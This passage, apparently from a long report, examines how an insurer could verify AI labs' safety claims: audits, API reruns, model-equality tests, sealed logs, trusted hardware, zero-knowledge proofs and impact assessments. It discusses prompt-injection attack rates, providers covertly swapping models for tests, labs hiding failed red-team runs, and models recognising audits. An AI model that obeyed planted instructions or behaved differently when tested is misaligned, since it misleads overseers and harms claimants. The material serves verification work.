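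The timetable makes the gap more serious. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The labs will therefore choose their auditors before the control standards are settled, whereas accountants want to see the criteria first. The labs could fix this by keeping the first contracts short or by letting the auditors revise the scope once the standards exist.

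When the first results arrive, an insurer's most useful question will be what the auditor examined. A lab can truthfully say it has appointed an independent auditor as soon as it signs the contract, but an auditor who is still negotiating access in January may have little to report by spring.

### Licensing the verifiers

Illinois and the Accord both let the lab choose its auditor. Some reformers would have the government decide who may conduct audits. Fathom, a non-profit whose representative co-wrote the AAL paper, has promoted a system of independent verification organisations. Under it, a government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a low risk of serious injury, and license private organisations to work out how to test for them. A lab would choose among the licensed organisations, which could lose their licences for approving unsafe products.

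This approach would spare governments from writing technical rules that go out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with several levels of accreditation for auditors and a non-profit body to inspect their work. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

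The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Illinois has prepared for such a federal law and could let labs follow the federal rules instead of its own if those rules required equivalent audits and incident reports.

Licensing alone can't stop labs from looking for the most lenient verifier. Licensed verifiers would compete for customers, and if the first to relax its tests won the most business, the others would be under pressure to follow. A regulator could publish each verifier's record of missed problems, or assign verifiers at random, but it would need enough staff to notice when standards slipped. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American regulators had let Boeing certify much of its own work.

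Licensing proposals also tend to offer labs something in return, which could make audits harmful to customers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that stalled in the legislature, would have given developers certified by a designated private body a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. If a similar defence covered commercial losses, and an insurer sued a lab because its claims model had leaked thousands of medical reports, the lab could use its certificate to defend itself. The audit would then have left the insurer worse off, unless it had made the leak less likely.

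Audits give labs some of this protection even without a special law. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit to a lab is evidence it can use in court. They note that a deployer benefits too, because it can show that it chose its supplier carefully. That would help the insurer if claimants sued it, but it might also leave the claimants with nobody to recover money from.

An audit can also count against a lab. If a report lists a weakness and the lab does nothing, the lab would be in a worse position than if it had never looked, because the report shows that it knew. An injured party can use the report only if it still exists and they can obtain it. Illinois helps with the first condition by requiring labs to keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. To reward audits without cutting off legal claims, a legislature could let courts treat an audit certificate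 as one piece of evidence about whether the lab took reasonable care, limited to the risks the auditor tested.

### Economic research

None of these schemes covers a lab's economic research. Brundage and colleagues explicitly leave economic transformation out of the AAL framework, though they say they don't oppose auditing it. The Illinois audit concerns catastrophic risk, the Accord covers controls on what models can do, and federal testers look for threats to national security.

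The omission is understandable, because auditors are scarce and a wrong number in the Anthropic Economic Index won't cause deaths. But the AAL-2 method would suit this research rather well. An auditor could draw a random sample of the conversations behind an Index table, check the labels Claude gave them and recompute the published shares. This is easier in some respects than checking a red-team result, because the conversations already exist and the auditor doesn't have to invent an attack.

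Auditing the economic research would take different people, because someone who is good at breaking into an AI agent may know nothing about occupational classification or survey weights. Labour economists know these subjects, but they would have to read private conversations under strict controls. Handa and colleagues' own check was so small that even a modest outside check on a proper random sample would be an advance. An auditor hired under the Accord to check whether the lab detects misuse might already have access to some of the same logs. The lab would then only have to widen the contract, and a group of large customers could reasonably ask it to.

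## Technical ways to check a claim without full disclosure

An insurer that relies on an auditor's report has to trust the auditor. Technical checks can reduce how much trust the insurer needs, and it can run some of them today without asking the lab for files. Others require the lab to take part, for example by sealing its records so that it can't secretly change them later, or by running a test on special hardware.

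| Method | What goes in | What it can show | What the buyer still takes on trust | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a test through the API | Published prompts and scoring rules | Whether the model on sale scores as the lab reported | That the provider treats test traffic like any other | Yes, if the prompts are public |
| Comparing outputs | The same prompts on two dates or from two sellers | Whether the answers differ | That the original was the model in the system card | Yes |
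| Private test set | Questions the lab hasn't seen | How the model handles unfamiliar cases | The tester, and what the lab does with the prompts | Yes, ideally shared among buyers |
| Reading room | Transcripts at the lab's premises | Whether the records support a figure | That the file is complete | Only if the lab agrees |
| Sealed log | Digital fingerprints of the records | That nobody changed the records afterwards | That they were accurate and complete to begin with | Only if the lab agrees |
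| Trusted execution environment (sealed hardware) | An encrypted model and test | That this model got this score on this test | The chip maker | Mostly for open-weight models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights and a test | The same, by mathematics | The proof software | Prototypes only |

### Rerunning a test through the API

A buyer can repeat a lab's test if the lab has published the prompts and scoring rules. Free tools such as Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, send the prompts to the model's API, save the answers and score them. For a few thousand short prompts, staff time will probably cost more than the usage fees.

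The main obstacle to checking red-team findings is the missing prompts. The insurer doesn't have the 1,810 attacks behind Astra's 8.5% attack success rate, and it couldn't confirm or refute that figure by testing with its own attacks.

Safeguards make results hard to compare even when the prompts are public. OpenAI switched off the production filters for its own jailbreak tests on Astra, which a customer can't do. If fewer jailbreaks worked for the insurer, the filters could explain the difference. Labs' usage terms also commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so the insurer would again need written permission.

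A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known public test prompts, answer them with the model it advertises and send everything else to a cheaper model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes. A frontier lab would risk a great deal for a modest saving, though a little-known reseller might not.

### Checking that the served model is the tested one

The dated name customers usually use to request a model is the simplest link to its system card, but the provider supplies that name. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even with open-source testing tools, outsiders can't confirm that the lab tested the system customers use or that the transcript is complete.

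Statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on the provider's word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. They send the same 25 or so prompts to both sources and collect about ten answers per prompt from each. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If k is that count, and x and y are answers from the two sources, the test measures:

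MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sources are the same model, answers match across the two sets about as often as within each set, so the result is close to zero. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets many times, recalculating the result each time, to see how far from zero it could get by chance.

The test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical change, such as quantisation (compressing a model to make it cheaper to run), about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from Meta's released weights, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two such results by chance.

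But Cai and colleagues later found that the same test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Text classifiers, which had distinguished different models well in earlier work, did no better than chance at telling a quantised model from the original. A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is even harder to detect. Log probabilities, the model's scores for possible next tokens, allow stronger tests, but as of March 2025 Anthropic's API didn't return them and OpenAI's returned only the top 20.

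A bigger problem for the insurer is that it has no reference model, because customers can't download Fable or Astra the way Gao and colleagues could download Llama. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test, but it also needs a reference model that the auditor can fully access. A customer of a closed model can still compare the lab's API with answers it saved earlier, or with the version a cloud company sells under the same name. These comparisons are inexpensive and worth running, but they can't establish that either version is the one in the system card.

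### How many trials a drift test needs

The insurer mainly wants to know whether the model has started to obey planted instructions more often, and may not care whether the wording of its answers has changed. Detecting an increase in these failures takes many more trials than detecting a change in wording, because the failures are rare.

Suppose the old version fails 1% of the time, and the insurer wants to notice if the new one fails 2% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The standard formula for the number of trials per version is:

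n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials of each version. The insurer would expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. With only 500 trials of each, it would detect the doubling about a quarter of the time.

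Detecting a rise in the attack success rate takes more trials when the model is safer. The insurer would need only about 200 trials per version to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, but about 23,500 to detect one from 0.1% to 0.2%. The trials also have to use different documents, because some attacks nearly always fail and others nearly always work. Running 23 documents 100 times each gives much weaker evidence than running 2,300 different documents once each.

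At an illustrative five cents per run, 4,600 runs would cost $230. Human grading would cost far more, so the insurer should plant instructions whose success a program can detect, such as an order to send a file to a particular address. The insurer should also finish testing the old version before the lab retires it. Weekly tests at the 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year on average, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before calling the lab.

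### Private tests, reading rooms and sealed logs

Few insurers will want to write 2,300 attack documents alone. A trade association could pay a specialist to write them, keep them private and run them on every new model. A lab couldn't have trained its model on the documents before the first run, but testing through the API sends them to the lab's servers. Buyers then have to trust the lab not to train on them, and the specialist should replace some of them for each test. Buyers also have to rely on the specialist's competence, since they can't inspect the documents themselves.

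A private test produces a new result, but to check the one the lab published, someone has to see the lab's records. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the lab's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse what the lab can't show anyone, although the auditor would then need to check that system too. A supervised reading room takes little more than the expert's time and the lab's, but the expert would have to trust that the lab had put everything in it.

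A cryptographic commitment can reduce that trust. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. For a red-team test, it could work like this:

1. Before the test, the lab writes down the model version, the attacks, the scoring rules and the number of runs, and publishes a hash of that plan.
2. After each run, it adds a random string to the transcript, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and hashes the result.
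3. It combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. It publishes this one with the system card.
4. Later, an auditor picks runs at random. The lab opens those transcripts, and the auditor recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them.

About 12 hashes are enough to show that a given transcript belongs to a log of 2,300. This takes negligible computing power, and a lab could start doing it with standard software.

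The auditor still has to open enough transcripts to catch errors. Suppose attacks succeeded in 46 of 2,300 runs, but the lab marked 23 of those successes as failures and reported 1% instead of 2%. An auditor who regraded 60 random transcripts would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one error, and would need to open nearly 300 for a 95% chance. A commitment also can't show that the records were honest when the lab sealed them. A lab could run the whole test five times and seal only the best attempt, so the plan has to come first, and an auditor would want the usage logs as well.

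An auditor with access to the model could also rerun some of the logged prompts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, explains that even an honest rerun may produce different words. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. One speaker presented a prototype that handles these differences.

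### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside or tamper with the program running there. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to run a test when the lab won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal the questions:

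1. The sealed environment starts from public software, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation.
2. The lab and the auditor check the attestation. The lab then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test.
3. The environment runs the test and releases only the total score.
4. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
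5. When customers use the model later, another sealed environment can attach a similar statement to each reply, showing that the reply came from the model with that score.

The last step would solve the insurer's identity problem, as long as the environment also included the lab's filters and system prompt. Without them, the attestation would cover only the model's weights, not the whole product.

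Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the full version on a GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its own prices ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of using ordinary processors without the sealed environment. Compression also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The audit's certificate would be authentic but would cover only the compressed model, even if a customer was using the full version.

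GPUs that support sealed environments have removed most of this overhead. On Nvidia's H100, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a larger increase in waiting times, about 21% for one small model and 27–30% for another. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Their company sells confidential computing and benefits from a low figure, but they also published the high one.

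Scale and security are therefore now bigger objections than speed. The AViD summary says that current systems are typically unsuitable for running the largest frontier models at scale, because the weights take up several terabytes. It also says that these systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker and its handling of the signing keys. An insurer could use this method now with an open-weight model on rented hardware. To use it with Fable or Astra, the insurer would need the lab to offer it.

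### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lab could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret.

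*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a method for proving test scores. The lab first translates the model into a list of arithmetic constraints. It then runs the test as usual and generates a proof for each answer. It bundles the proofs with the model's hash, and anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A further proof can hide the individual answers and reveal only the total. If a customer later doubts that a reply came from the same model, it can ask the lab to prove that it did.

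In 2024, proving a model's inference was far too slow for commercial use. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters, when commercial models had billions. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves inference while keeping the weights hidden, and demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. The overhead per GPU was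 72 to 94 times that of ordinary use.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a rival system, notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser criterion. FlashProve also doesn't detect when a reply has been cut short, so a lab could end a red-team transcript just before the model obeyed a planted instruction, and the proof would still be valid. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the FlashProve paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

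Sable proves the whole reply. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that length, proving a 2,300-document test would cost about $150 and take 59 hours on one GPU, which is affordable for an audit. The proofs would fill about 325 gigabytes. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs (nine tests of this size) would reveal a closed model's weights.

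Both systems' proofs also work on a whole-number version of the model, because rounding in ordinary inference can vary from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For the proof to apply to the product, a lab would have to both red-team and sell the whole-number version.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and proving random samples of its computation. Song acknowledges that at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass, and estimates that lowering this limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Spot checks can be very fast if the buyer accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that seals a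 record of the model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens only part of it. A full proof of the same model with an older system took 388 seconds.

No proof or attestation can show that a test measured the right thing. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If none of the 2,300 documents hid its instructions in white text, the insurer would have verified results for other attacks but none for the kind it needs to know about. The grading can also be wrong. When another model judges whether an answer is harmful, a proof can confirm that the model gave a particular verdict but not that the verdict was correct.

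### Economic data

Economic research has the opposite problem, since the prompts for the Anthropic Economic Index are public but the conversations aren't. Statistical agencies have long had to give researchers access to records they can't publish, and labs could borrow three of their methods.

The simplest method is to publish totals with random noise added, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. Under differential privacy, the usual standard, a lab would limit how many conversations each account can contribute, then add noise with an average size equal to that limit divided by a privacy setting, ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With a limit of ten conversations and ε = 1, each published count would be off by ten on average. That error is trivial for a task with 10,000 conversations, but a task with 15 could easily appear to have 5 or 25. An insurer interested in claims adjusters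 would probably look at the small counts.

Noisy totals can't show whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly, and neither can the totals Anthropic already publishes. Each new release about the same conversations further weakens their privacy protection, so the lab would have to limit how many questions researchers may ask.

A lab can give economists synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that resemble the real ones, so they can write and test an analysis. The lab then runs the finished code on the real data and returns the results. This last step is essential because synthetic records contain only the patterns that the lab built into them. If the lab hadn't modelled how long people had used Claude, an economist wouldn't find the 5-point gap in success between experienced and newer users in the synthetic data, even if the gap was real. The economist also has to trust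 the lab to run the code on the real data, unless a trusted execution environment can attest that it did.

Secure research access is the only one of the three methods that lets outsiders check the task labels against the conversations. Britain's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a controlled setting, and its staff check the results before releasing them. A lab could do the same for a few labour economists, provided its users had agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. An economist who checked 1,000 random conversations could estimate the accuracy of the labels to within about two percentage points. At two minutes each, this would take about 33 hours. This would reduce privacy more than publishing noisy totals, since outsiders would read real conversations, but only a few people would read them and the public would get a much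 better check.

A buyer can't get any of this for the Index today. But an insurer can run Anthropic's published prompts on its own staff's conversations and have experienced claims handlers check a sample of the labels. This would show how often the method misclassifies the kind of work the insurer cares about, though it wouldn't verify the national figures.

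## Using a lab's evidence in a buyer's impact assessment

Even if an auditor confirmed every figure in a system card, the insurer would still have to decide whether to use the model on its insurance claims. It can set out that decision in an impact assessment, a document in which a company judges whom a particular use of AI could affect, how, and with what safeguards. The insurer is assessing a product built around the model for its own staff and claimants, so it has to work out which of the lab's findings about the model also hold for that product.

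### The questions in an impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation first describes the system's purpose and its intended and unintended uses. It then describes the data and models, the places and languages of use, and the people the system affects. It lists the benefits and harms for those people, the ways the system could fail or be misused, and how the organisation will address these problems. It also sets thresholds for sensitive uses and reviews the assessment after launch.

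The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before they first use the system. The assessment has to cover:

- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee it
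- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

This duty starts in December 2027, like the Act's other high-risk rules, and probably won't cover a claims assistant. It will apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An insurer that fills in the form for its pricing system could easily use it for claims too. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template* notes that the EU's AI Office is still developing an official questionnaire. Until it appears, companies can consult *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) for the elements of a model template.

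Article 27 doesn't require a number for how likely each harm is, so an insurer could just write "the assistant may wrongly suggest refusing a claim". But its risk committee needs to know whether this will happen to five claimants a year or five thousand. A failure rate from the lab's system card might seem to provide that estimate.

### From the model to the product

Differences in instructions alone can make such a figure misleading. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 60% on conversations about self-harm without a system prompt and 94% with one. The software around the model can matter too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models up to 2,617 test questions each, first directly and then through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work). The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, sensible refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).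 Gringras scored 60,112 answers.

Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by only about 0.8 percentage points on average, from 75.9%. One let the model use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task into smaller questions, asks the model each one separately and combines the answers, which is a natural way to read a 200-page claim file. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 85.2% to 69.7%, about level with Llama 4 Maverick's. Opus had led by 18 points when Gringras tested the two models without a scaffold. An insurer that had picked Opus for its safety scores would have lost nearly all of that advantage.

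Much of the drop may come from the test itself, because most questions were multiple-choice and the model rarely saw the answer options when it worked on the pieces. In a separate comparison, Gringras found that switching the same questions from multiple-choice to open answers moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although this also changed the grading method. So the 7.3 points don't predict how much less safe a claims assistant would be. But splitting a claim file could cause a similar problem, since the model might read a medical report on page 90 without seeing the exclusion on page 3. The scaffolds were also simpler than most commercial products. Gringras discloses that Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software. Excluding Opus, the average drop was 5.6 points.

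#### Fine-tuning

An insurer might also fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on examples such as old claims letters. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless material about maths, code, medicine, law or general tasks. In 15 of 16 combinations, the models then refused fewer harmful requests. Legal material lowered the refusal rate by 28 percentage points in one model and 36 in another. Code lowered one Llama model's refusal rate from 78% to 14% but barely affected a Qwen model's, so the insurer couldn't have predicted the damage from the subject matter.

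In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One medical version of that model gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another to 4.8%. A new release can also change the result without any fine-tuning by the customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the questions, and the newer GPT-5.5 to 4.1%.

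The measurements are also unstable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can appear to make a model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the grader. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and frontier models may be less affected. Even so, an insurer that fine-tunes a model should not rely on the lab's safety scores until it has repeated the relevant tests.

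#### Languages and people

Safety results seem to carry over between languages fairly well for the strongest models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares scores on 670 English prompts with those on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Weaker models can have larger gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful prompts in English, but to 35 of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined.

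Government institutes found a smaller gap when they tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest. An insurer buying a frontier model probably has little reason to worry about how well it refuses harmful requests in other languages. But the insurer still wouldn't know whether the model reads a Bengali medical report correctly, because a model can refuse to help with a crime in a language it reads badly.

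The same answer can also be safe for one person and harmful to another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models for health and financial advice, then had another model rate the answers for safety from 1 to 7. The same answers averaged about 5 when the rater had no information about the user, and about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt or chronic illness. The scores depend on the rater, whose judgements the researchers didn't formally validate against human experts. But a similar difference is plausible in insurance, where a quick, reduced settlement might suit a wealthy claimant but badly hurt one who is behind on rent.

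### A claims assistant, question by question

Suppose the insurer handles 500,000 claims a year and builds its assistant on GPT-6 Astra through the API. The assistant reads each file, writes a summary and suggests paying, reducing or refusing the claim. A claims handler makes the decision. The table rates how well the lab's evidence fits eight questions from the assessment. "Answered" means that the evidence addresses the question, though it may not have been audited.

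| Question | What the lab can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lab store claim files securely? | SOC 2 report | Answered |
| Could someone use the model to help make a weapon? | Tests by specialists, with and without safeguards | Answered |
| Can a claimant's document give the assistant orders? | 8.5% attack success rate on other tasks | Partly answered |
| Might the assistant reveal private details in ordinary work? | Security controls and general privacy tests | Partly answered |
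| Does it treat similar claimants alike? | General tests of bias and languages | Partly answered |
| How often does it suggest refusing a valid claim? | General medical and reasoning scores | Only the insurer can answer |
| Do handlers notice when it is wrong? | Advice on human review | Only the insurer can answer |
| How many handlers will the insurer need in two years? | National and usage figures | Only the insurer can answer |

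The attack success rate is a useful warning about planted instructions, but the damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can't send emails or approve payments, an attacker who takes control of it can still distort a summary but can't directly steal money. The insurer controls those permissions and can test them even if it never learns how Gray Swan got the 8.5%.

Privacy failures don't require an attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes tested whether agents mishandle sensitive information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, without malicious prompting. One risk they examined was that an agent might not consider who would read its output. The insurer could test for this by having the assistant write to a garage about a damaged car when the file also contains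 the driver's medical diagnosis.

A fairness test can miss bias if it uses only clear-cut cases. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, collected 19,800 outputs from 11 models asked to prioritise emergency calls. The models showed bias when the seriousness of an incident was unclear, but very little when the call made it obvious. An insurer that tested only straightforward claims could therefore miss bias in disputed ones, where a handler is most likely to want advice.

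*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant bias after correction for multiple testing. But the models nearly always recognised the more transparent tests as audits, and their preference for the first candidate in a list was as large as any demographic difference measured. The insurer should therefore put test claims into its normal queue one at a time, with names changed, and include some on which experienced handlers disagree.

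The insurer could test whether handlers notice errors by slipping deliberately wrong suggestions into a pilot and counting how many they accept. It should tell staff that this will happen at some point and keep the test claims away from real payments. It should also vary the workload, because a handler who checks everything carefully with 20 files a day may not with 60.

### What 300 claims can show

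Before launch, the insurer could test how often the assistant suggests refusing or reducing claims that should be paid in full. It might draw 300 claims at random from the past year, have two experienced handlers agree on the right outcome for each, and compare the assistant's suggestions with those outcomes. It should write down what counts as a failure before looking at the results.

Suppose the assistant makes no such mistakes. As with a red-team test in which every attack fails, the true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If claims fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

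p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

With 500,000 claims a year, an upper bound of 1% means the test can't rule out 5,000 failures, though the true number may be far lower, even zero. One failure in the 300 test cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 8,000 claims. To lower the bound to 500 claims a year, the insurer would need about 3,000 test cases without a failure.

The 300 claims also have to resemble the ones the assistant will see. If 2% of claims come with documents in another language, a random sample of 300 would contain about six of them. No failures in six cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, or 3,900 of the insurer's 10,000 such claims. The insurer would need a separate sample of these claims to say much about them. The calculation doesn't work for deliberate fraud, because fraudsters look for documents that cause failures.

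A wrong suggestion harms a claimant only if the handler accepts it. If the pilot showed that handlers catch four out of five wrong suggestions, the upper bound of 5,000 failures would mean up to about 1,000 harmed claimants. The committee could compare that number with the errors handlers make now, which the insurer should measure on the same 300 files. Even if a 1% failure rate seems unacceptable when considered alone, it might be better than the existing process.

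After launch, handlers could recheck 250 random claims a month without seeing the assistant's suggestion first. After a year, these would form a single sample of 3,000, but only if the model and its set-up stayed the same. If the insurer changed models every four months, it would have about 1,000 cases for each version. Even if it found no failures in those cases, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, or 1,500 claims a year.

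### How many claims handlers

ISO/IEC 42005's introduction lists "unwanted reductions in workforce" among the possible negative effects of AI, so the insurer has good reason to ask about its own staff in the assessment. If each of its 500,000 annual claims takes an hour to handle and each handler spends 1,500 hours a year on claims, it needs about 333 handlers.

If the assistant saves 15 minutes of reading per claim but adds 5 minutes of checking, the insurer needs about 278 staff. If checking takes 15 minutes, the insurer still needs 333. If checking takes 5 minutes but a bad winter brings 10% more claims, the insurer needs 306. Management might also keep all 333 and promise faster decisions. The insurer can measure reading and checking times in a pilot, but the number of claims depends partly on the weather, and management has to decide how to use any time saved.

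National figures can't supply these numbers. The 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for 22- to 25-year-olds is between groups spread across many employers. If the insurer had 40 handlers in that age group, forecasting eight fewer posts would be a mistake, because some employers could have cut half their junior posts while others hired more. The Anthropic Economic Index can show that people use Claude for tasks like a claims handler's, but not what their employers did with any time they saved.

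The outside evidence is still useful for choosing what to monitor. If one in ten handlers leaves each year, the insurer could go from 333 handlers to 278 in under two years by not replacing those who leave. The redundancy count would be zero, although young people would have lost a way into the job. The assessment should track vacancies and promotions as well as headcount, and specify who will train handlers five years from now if the assistant does the simple claims.

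### How hiring audits went wrong in New York

New York City employers have already faced a version of the insurer's problem. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars them from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but software vendors often hold the data. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law's purpose as making employers account for how their systems behave "toward the actual population of job seekers".

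The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Employers can decide whether their tool falls under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, a situation earlier researchers called "null compliance".

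The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's data its audit used. They concluded that the audits of HireVue's tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted probably contained results from the same underlying analyses.

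Pooling employers' data can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects half of each group. The tenth sets a stricter cutoff, and the tool selects 20% of the men and 12% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.6. The pooled ratio would be 0.98, and the tenth employer could post that figure on its website without breaking the law.

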